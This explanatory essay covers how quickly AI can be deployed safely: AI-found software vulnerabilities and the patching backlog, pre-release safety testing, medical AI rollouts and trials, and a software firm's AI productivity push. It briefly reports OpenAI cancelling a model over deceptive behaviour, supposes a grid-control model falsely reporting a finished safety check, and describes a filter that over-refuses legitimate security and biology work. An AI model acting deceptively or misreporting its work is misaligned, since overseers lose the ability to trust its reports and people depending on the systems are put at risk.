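A fix protects only the people who install it. One flaw, in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, could have let a criminal pass off a fake bank website as genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but manufacturers still have to get the new version into their devices. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. A researcher at the security firm Dream saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. Installing fixes is also becoming more work. Microsoft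 alone released more than 600 in July.

### Three patches a day

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to dashboard text preserved by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

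| | May 22 | November 2 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

If Anthropic had stopped reporting new flaws on November 2, maintainers would have needed about three years and nine months to clear the backlog at that pace:

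$$\frac{4{,}458}{3.24} \approx 1{,}370 \text{ days}$$

If reports keep coming at 21 a day, the backlog will never clear. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but patching doesn't seem to have sped up much. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 patches in early September, so the pace was roughly three to four a day both before and after that.

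The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic has to find the patch itself. If maintainers had patched twice as many flaws as Anthropic knew about, clearing the rest would take about 19 months. But maintainers had to read more than 21 reports a day. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its total in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), but maintainers had already received them.

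The backlog is longer than the two-week average for patching a serious flaw would produce. If 21 reports arrived each day and each took two weeks to patch, only about 21 × 14 = 294 would be open at a time. But the average dates from May and presumably covers only flaws already patched, leaving out those still waiting. These may include the hardest to fix and those in projects where nobody has time.

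### Owners who fix their own code

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high-severity. Across all its April releases it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

Firefox is open source too, so open code alone doesn't explain the slow patching elsewhere. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the browser well, and it could put many of them on the same problem. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months but doesn't say what other work it postponed. Firefox also normally updates itself, so fixes reach users sooner.

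Mozilla had also prepared. After Anthropic sent it some flaws in February, Mozilla built a system around an older Claude model to find bugs, remove duplicates and track each bug until a fix shipped. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla could swap it in for the older model. Like the approved cloud behind GenAI.mil, this system was in place before the rush began.

In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, some 30 times the open-source rate. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic didn't give the number of companies or the severity of the flaws. Fixing an internal program is also easier than changing a library that thousands of other programs depend on.

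Still, Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, and that seems right. A company that owns its code doesn't need to persuade an outsider that a flaw is real or agree with one on when to reveal it. Its managers can tell programmers to drop other work that same day and fix it. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere, whom nobody can order to spend the week on security.

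Paying maintainers to work full-time could help, but hiring strangers to assist them would run into Brooks's law, because the few people who understand the code would have to teach the newcomers. AI models can draft patches, but maintainers still have to review them before release. Anthropic is also working with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports.

The US government has concentrated on coordination. President Trump's June 2 executive order called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to validate flaws and prioritize fixes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The clearinghouse was accepting reports by mid-July. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, criticized the order for not specifying how flaws found by machines would reach the people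 who defend systems. A clearinghouse could stop several teams from reporting the same flaw to one volunteer, but someone would still have to write the patch.

### Schneier, VulnCheck and the unchecked reports

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

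Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before people have installed the fixes. The software industry usually waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing them. In the meantime Anthropic publishes a ledger with a *hash* of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody changed the details. This partly answers Schneier, but outsiders can't judge the quality of a finding until the details come out, because the hash of a trivial bug looks no different from that of a dangerous one.

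Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has examined the public entries. In September Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first, and late reports waste their time on problems already solved.

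VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, noting that the ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, just 15 more than in September. The figure of 217 probably understates the repairs. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, which might explain part of the gap. The 37,966 findings also include almost 33,000 that Anthropic didn't count as reported to a maintainer, so the low percentage mostly reflects delays before maintainers got involved.

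VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. That could mean the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, or that people fixed them in time.

The complaint about duplicates is harder to dismiss. The ledger's count of duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. If maintainers are the scarcest people in the process, reporting the same flaw to them twice slows the whole effort.

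Anthropic has begun to skip the outside reviewers more often. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026).

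Human review may well limit how many flaws Anthropic can report, but it isn't what limits repairs, since 21 flaws are reported each day and only three are patched. Without that review, maintainers would receive more reports and have to check them themselves. That could still suit a project with paid staff and spare time, and participation is voluntary.

Early results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are discouraging. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports through Glasswing by November 6. The curl project had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet decided on the other nine.

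Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. The two figures measure different things because the reviewers' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix, while a maintainer also considers whether a bug matters for security in that particular program. One project isn't enough to judge the quality of the reports, but curl's experience shows how much sorting a maintainer may have to do.

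Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers by October 8, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In November, after removing duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, it counted only 3,225, so roughly a third of the reports may have been repeats or mistakes. Anthropic had not responded to VulnCheck's criticisms when Poireault published on November 11. The closest it had come to a reply was admitting in October that it couldn't check findings fast enough.

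### Nine weeks until a public version

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to users it chose, which let it deploy the model before it had safeguards for a general release. Bloomberg News reported that a few unauthorized people still got access on the day of the announcement. On May 22, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

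Eighteen days later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class for the general public. That was 63 days after Glasswing began. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners and other approved users. Fable 5 passes requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Before release, Anthropic ran its own safety evaluations and had staff and outsiders try to get around the safeguards.

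Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first, so the filters would also catch some legitimate work. This is a sensible way to save time in an emergency, because an overly broad filter is probably quicker to build than a precise one and the developer can relax it later. Until then, some honest security researchers and biologists get worse answers.

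The public had Fable 5 for three days before the US government intervened. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in late June, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

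A government order could shut off a model within hours because Anthropic ran it on servers the company controlled. The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software. The public waited 85 days from April 7 for lasting access.

To avoid another shutdown, Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. The June 2 executive order had already proposed that developers voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. In a project like Glasswing, this arrangement could delay the first repairs by up to a month unless the partners got access at the same time.

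### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that failed its tests

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model behaved deceptively and didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report described in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Restricting such a model to trusted users wouldn't solve this problem, because the model can misbehave even when its user is honest.

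OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. It isn't clear how much of that time went into fixing the faults, since GPT-6.2 may already have been in development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a section on deception.

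SecureBio, an outside tester that studies biological risks, got access to the model on October 26 and sent its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early version with some outer safeguards switched off to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. On one test, which asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model refused only 2.1% of the time. Earlier OpenAI models tested this way had refused every time.

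SecureBio received updated versions on November 6, and the new one refused every request with the same outer safeguards off. The final report followed on November 13. Every version with full safeguards on had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have gotten this help even without the fix. But the gap would have mattered if somebody had bypassed the outer safeguards, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

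### What skipping the tests would save

In these cases, skipping the tests and safeguards would have saved somewhere between a few weeks and about two months. An official deciding whether to do that could compare two quantities. Suppose skipping a test brings useful deployment forward by $t$ weeks, each worth a benefit $b$. Let $p$ be the chance that the test would have found a serious fault that the developer could then have fixed, and $H$ the harm that the fault would do. Skipping makes sense only if

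$$b\,t > p\,H$$

$t$ measures how much earlier the whole deployment becomes useful, so it is zero if the test can run while a hospital waits for chips. An earlier public release of a Mythos-class model would have done little for volunteer maintainers, who already had more reports than they could handle. It might have helped companies with their own programmers find and fix more of their own flaws. But it would also have helped attackers, who can exploit flaws without waiting for a maintainer.

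The chance of finding something serious isn't negligible either. GPT-6.1 failed its tests outright, and SecureBio found a gap in GPT-6.2. Cases like these are more likely to make the news than uneventful tests, so they aren't a reliable basis for estimating $p$. Still, an official who assumed a new model was fine because the previous one had been would have been wrong about GPT-6.2's refusals.

The possible harm depends on who gets the model and what it can do in their systems. A deceptive model that drafts letters might waste a few hours of a clerk's time. If the same model ran part of a power grid, it could falsely report that it had finished a safety check, and the operators might find out too late. Switching the model off would stop further damage but wouldn't restore power or recover stolen data. If the developer had published the model's weights, no one could switch off every copy.

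In an emergency, an official could shorten the testing without abandoning it. SecureBio found the missing refusals in four days, and it had access for 22 days before the public release. A government could start with a few trained users and a model on the developer's own servers, then widen access as longer tests finish. But if testing had stopped after the first four days, nobody would have checked that the repair worked, because OpenAI didn't supply the repaired version until a week later.

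## Medical AI: quick hospital rollouts and slow trials

SecureBio needed only four days to find the gap in GPT-6.2's refusals, because a tester can read a model's answer as soon as it appears. Medical tools often take longer to check. If an AI tool finds no cancer in a scan, doctors may have to wait a year or two to learn whether it missed one.

### COVID-19 models in 2020

In early 2020 researchers rushed to build models that would diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) published the first version of their review of these models, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, on April 7, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. An update covered 145 models, 50 of which predicted how severe a case would become. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic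 medical records*, the reviewers called all 50 "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic".

Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 were relevant and 62 passed a quality check. None of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

Several of the models were trained using X-rays of children aged one to five as examples of people without COVID-19, so a model could score well just by telling children from adults.

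Many studies were also very small. One used lung scans from 27 patients to predict deaths and reported an AUC of 0.90, meaning the method would rate a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 90% of the time. The study gave a range of 0.87 to 0.93, but a standard formula puts the margin of error for 27 patients at no less than 0.11 either way.

Wynants and colleagues also found that studies commonly left out patients who were still in the hospital when data collection ended, instead of waiting for their outcomes. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, and two weeks later 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in bed. Leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 25%. If six of them later die, the true rate is 16%, and a model trained on the early data will overestimate the risk of death.

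A few more weeks would have fixed that fault, but a model that works in one hospital can still fail in another. *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models* tested four severity models on new patients and found that their accuracy varied by region.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Most of the COVID-19 models were research projects, but five years later Chinese hospitals put a new model straight into clinical work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and use for free, on January 20, 2025. Among China's top 100 hospitals, the first installed a DeepSeek model on February 10. By March 10, 33 of them had 37 installations, and by late June, 48 had 58, according to Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*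 (2025) reports that at least 300 hospitals across the country were using DeepSeek for diagnosis or decision support by early March.

Hospitals deployed DeepSeek without an emergency order. Jiang and colleagues suggest that publicity on social media made hospitals afraid of seeming backward. Deployment was also fairly easy. Most hospitals that described their setup ran the model on their own machines, which kept patient data in the building. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full model costs at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year to run, while the smallest version priced costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan.

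The smaller versions are *distilled* models, which were trained to imitate the full one and are somewhat less capable. Only two of the ten hospitals Lv and colleagues looked at outside the top 20 had chosen the full model. A patient therefore can't infer much about the "DeepSeek" in a local hospital from a good test result for the full R1. Jiang and colleagues counted 58 installations and found no information about the version for 32 of them.

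According to the hospitals' announcements, 35 of the 58 DeepSeek installations were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with medical records, 28 with appointments and 23 with choosing treatments or drugs. For 21 installations, the hospital mentioned testing the model first. Only 13 announcements gave a result, and none explained how the hospital had done the test.

Hospitals that gave results for diagnosis reported 90–100% accuracy. Published studies that compared DeepSeek's answers with a known diagnosis found 62–89%. These studies were also weak. The median study used 21 cases, so one more correct answer would raise its score by almost five percentage points. None of the studies tested a model that a hospital had installed. In a more recent review, Zhang (2026) still describes the evidence on DeepSeek in health care as mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

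In April 2025, Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, and other physicians warned in *JAMA* that DeepSeek could produce plausible but false answers and that doctors might rely on them too much. Doctors who were more careful would have to check its output while patients waited. The group also pointed out that running the model on site makes each hospital responsible for its own security, which many aren't good at. Wong told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, test and monitor an AI model in a health care setting.

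The risk depends on how many doctors use the model, which may be far fewer than the installation figures suggest. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. About 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80% of all respondents had never used it to help write clinical notes. Even if everyone who had used it for notes worked at an institution that had installed it, just over half of the respondents at those institutions had not. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, which may have attracted those already interested in AI. The survey also provides little evidence about diagnosis. Still, its results are consistent with the ChinAI newsletter's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, whose title describes DeepSeek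 adoption in China.

In August 2026, 18 months after the first installation, China issued a framework that requires clinical validation before an AI system can help doctors make diagnoses, according to ITA Beijing Office's *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026). Hospitals must also tell patients about the AI and set up ethics committees to review software updates. Later that month the government released ethical guidelines for research on AI medical imaging. If the validation rule covers systems already in use, hundreds of hospitals will have to run tests that many of them seem to have skipped.

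### The targets for 2027 and 2030

Chinese officials also have adoption targets to meet. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published "AI Plus," a plan to spread AI through the whole economy. That November the National Health Commission and four other bodies set goals for medicine. The table combines the State Council's plan with the health goals in Henan government's *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare* (2025) and Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025).

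| | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus, whole economy | Over 70% "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents | Over 90% |
| Health sector | Reliable medical datasets, and widespread use of AI in primary care, clinical decisions and patient services | AI help with diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary care institutions, including village clinics, and wide use of AI imaging and decision support in larger hospitals |

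The 70% and 90% figures aren't specific to hospitals, and the United States Studies Centre notes that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. A clinic could meet such a target by installing software that its staff never use. The health goals are adoption targets, so a province could also reach them without showing that patients are healthier.

AI use in small clinics is still limited, but it has grown. In March 2026 the head of a large hospital in Anhui province told CGTN (2026) that big hospitals used AI widely but that adoption at the grassroots was still limited. By mid-August Ant Group's health app had served more than 5 million residents, and doctors at some community clinics now see AI prompts in the software they already use, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

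The same article describes a cancer screening campaign in the city of Wuxi, where AI picked out people at high risk and doctors then examined them. Health officials there report finding liver and lung cancer at much higher rates in this group than in the general population. But any sensible way of choosing high-risk people would do that. If doctors invited elderly smokers, for example, they would find more lung cancer. To judge the AI, Wuxi would have to compare it with an ordinary questionnaire and count the cancers that later appear in people the AI rated as low-risk, which takes time.

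### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden did wait for the later cancers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which tested whether AI could help radiologists read mammograms, X-rays of the breast. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the design. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

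The trial's early results covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The final results cover *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are often aggressive, so their number is a good measure of how well screening works.

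| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers, so it passed narrowly. Both groups had about the same number of false alarms.

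The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant. It might look like something the researchers could have known on the day of the screening, but they had to wait for this figure as well. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, including the ones that screening missed:

$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%$$

Two years of follow-up may not be long enough either. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 could be slow-growing cancers that AI helped find earlier than a later screening would have. Some could be cancers that would never have caused trouble, so the women were treated unnecessarily. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and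 had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help settle the question. The effect on deaths would take longer still to measure, and Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, describes the interval cancer rate as a stand-in for deaths, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

### What an emergency authorization can shorten

The trial took almost five years from the first woman's enrollment to publication in *The Lancet*.

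| Stage | Dates | Length | Could an order shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling the women | April 12, 2021 – December 7, 2022 | 20 months | Mostly, by adding clinics |
| Waiting until the last women reached two years | December 2022 – December 2024 | 24 months | No |
| Collecting records, analysis and publication | December 2024 – end of January 2026 | 14 months | Mostly, with more staff and faster review |

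Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says all participants had completed follow-up by December 2025, so part of the last stage may have been spent waiting for records from cancer registries, which can be slow. For the interim results, the team avoided this delay by checking the patient records of every woman called back for more tests. A government could pay for more of these checks.

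Even if unlimited money had allowed ten times as many clinics to enroll the women in two months, and the analysis to be finished in another two, the trial would still have lasted 2 + 24 + 2 = 28 months.

An *emergency authorization* lets people use a medical product before it has met the normal standard of evidence. Regulators can also drop some paperwork, move the product to the front of the review queue, and look at early results while the trial continues. Companies can start one phase of testing before the previous one ends. These measures save time that people would otherwise spend waiting for each other.

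A bigger trial can also save time if what the researchers are counting happens often. Suppose they need $E$ events, such as infections or cancers, to get a clear answer. With $N$ participants and $r$ events per person per year, the follow-up takes

$$t = \max\left(L,\ \frac{E}{N\,r}\right)$$

where $L$ is the time the effect needs to appear. Adding participants shortens the second term but not $L$.

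COVID-19 vaccines had a short $L$ and frequent events. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and eventually enrolled more than 43,000 volunteers. By mid-November, 170 of them had caught COVID-19, nearly all in the placebo group, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on December 11. The FDA still required a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, because side effects need time to appear.

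Interval cancers are much rarer. The Swedish trial counted 175 among almost 106,000 women in two years. They are more common in the second year after a clear mammogram than in the first. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, compared women who had clear mammograms with women who weren't screened. Among women in their forties, the screened group's cancer rate was nearly 40% of the other group's in the first year and nearly 70% in the second. On those figures, only about 36% of two years' interval cancers appear in the first year, so a one-year trial would need roughly 290,000 women to count 175. If the rate were steady, it would need only twice as many women as the Swedish trial. A one-year trial would also miss the cancers that appear in the second year, which may differ from those in the first.

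Hospitals can test a new AI system in days by running it on mammograms from several years ago, because they already know which of those women later developed cancer. Before the Swedish trial, researchers did this with the same version of the AI. The AI gave its highest risk score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and to 45% of the interval cancers they had missed. An emergency order to open archives like these could save years.

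But an archive can't show what a radiologist will do with the AI's advice. This problem appeared in the United States with an older generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and Medicare later paid extra for its use. By 2008 American radiologists were using such software on about three-quarters of screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared readings with and without it and found no improvement on any measure they used.

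### Deploying first and measuring during the rollout

Waiting for final trial results can also harm patients. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. The interim results appeared in August 2023, two and a half years before the final ones. A country that screens a million women a year and waited for the final results would have missed the chance to find about 3,500 cancers earlier, though some of those might not have needed treatment. Many Swedish regions had already started using AI by the time the final results came out. Lång says there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a region only has to add the software to its existing systems.

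Those regions could rely on a randomized safety check that covered 80,000 women. The Chinese hospitals that installed DeepSeek in February 2025 had no comparable check. Their rollout also differed from the telehealth waivers of 2020, which let doctors do familiar work over the phone.

If an official decides not to wait for trials, the rollout can supply much of the evidence, but only if there is a fair comparison group. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a study of AI in Germany's national screening program while radiologists were already using it. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the cases they read with it may have differed from the rest.

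A lottery avoids this problem. Suppose a government wants an AI tool in 40 hospitals but has enough chips for only ten more each month. If it draws the order at random, the hospitals still waiting can serve as the comparison group. This doesn't lengthen the average wait, which depends on the chip supply. For mammograms, the comparison would remain useful even after every hospital had the AI. If two radiologists read a woman's images without AI in the first month, she stays in the comparison group for that screening round, and researchers can check two years later whether she developed cancer.

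The official should also decide beforehand which early results would stop the rollout. The Swedish team set a minimum of three cancers found per 1,000 women and checked it once 80,000 had enrolled. The AI group had 6.1, so the trial continued. A limit like this can catch a tool that is failing badly, though it would miss one slightly worse than two radiologists. Lång wants continuous monitoring as AI screening spreads, since results could vary between regions and over time, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The Swedish results come from one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so they only partly apply to a hospital with a different system or newer staff.

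Many medical uses of AI don't need a two-year wait. A doctor can check a draft clinical note against a recording of the visit the same afternoon, and an emergency department often learns within days whether a diagnosis was right. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reports a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. A hospital can measure such a gain in a week by counting calls and staff hours, but finding out whether patients do better could take much longer. An official who needs to move quickly could start with notes, appointments and follow-up calls, and let AI influence a cancer diagnosis only where someone is tracking patients' outcomes.

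## A software firm that ordered its output doubled

Software should be one of the easiest fields in which to deploy AI quickly. Nobody has to build or ship anything physical, and a programmer can often tell within minutes whether new code runs, whereas a cancer screening trial takes years. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. If capable AI can remove the delays in its own deployment, software companies should be among the first to notice.

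In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, but don't name the company. It paid for the AI tools without limiting the number of users or the amount of computing they could buy, so neither budgets nor access held anyone back.

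### Ten months to double

In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, so by this measure the company had doubled its output two months before the deadline.

The email prompted many people to start using the tools but had little other effect, and output barely moved in June. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. To estimate this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed the change among developers at the firm whose AI use had stayed the same. If adopters produced 30% more and the others produced 10% more, for example, the researchers would attribute an increase of about 18% (1.30/1.10) to AI.

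Developers were producing about 1.5 times as much after three months with AI and twice as much after nine. The main estimate controls for anything that affected the whole company in a given month and is lower, at 1.46 times as much by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though those methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. The company doubled its pull requests, but AI may not have caused all of the increase.

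A public target also gives people a reason to split one change into several small ones. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so that doesn't seem to have happened. New features and bug fixes both more than doubled, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI tools tend to write long code, and He and colleagues note that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

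The age of the code mattered more than the engineer's seniority. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This is discouraging for an emergency deployment, because hospitals, ministries and power companies run a lot of old software.

It is hard to tell whether another company would also need ten months. Anthropic released two much better coding models during the study, in November 2025 and February 2026, and the share of pull requests that the firm labeled as written by AI rose fastest after the November release, eventually reaching about 90%. A company starting today would face a similar wait if developers were slow because they needed practice, but it could go faster if they were waiting for better models. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. When they tested a made-up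 release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

### Who checked the extra code

The company was also hiring, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, and software did the rest of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
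| A review by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total tripled and their share grew from 11% to 32%. The number with a written human comment grew only about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month before and after the change.

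If the company had still required written comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they actually did, the total number of pull requests could have grown only 1.7-fold. Output per developer would then have risen by about 13% instead of doubling. Reviewers could perhaps have dropped other work to review more, so 13% is pessimistic. But much of the doubling depended on the company accepting less human review.

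The best evidence that this did no great harm is that the share of changes developers later *reverted*, or undid, didn't rise. But the company was making more changes, so the same share meant more faults. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, and because the staff had also grown, the company was probably undoing about twice as many changes a month. That may be acceptable for customer-support software, where an engineer can undo a bad change in minutes. A power company would care much more about the number of failures than about their share. Counting reverts also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

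AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author. One would expect this delay if human attention was the binding constraint. The company kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began letting software approve some changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives similar figures for public AI projects run by 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents became common. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the most automation. AI explains at most part of the gap, because the same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

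### From code to shipped software

He and colleagues measured pull requests, but customers care about the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, through several generations of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of agents that complete a task alone, agents that work alongside the developer, and *autocomplete*, which suggests code as a person types.

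| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

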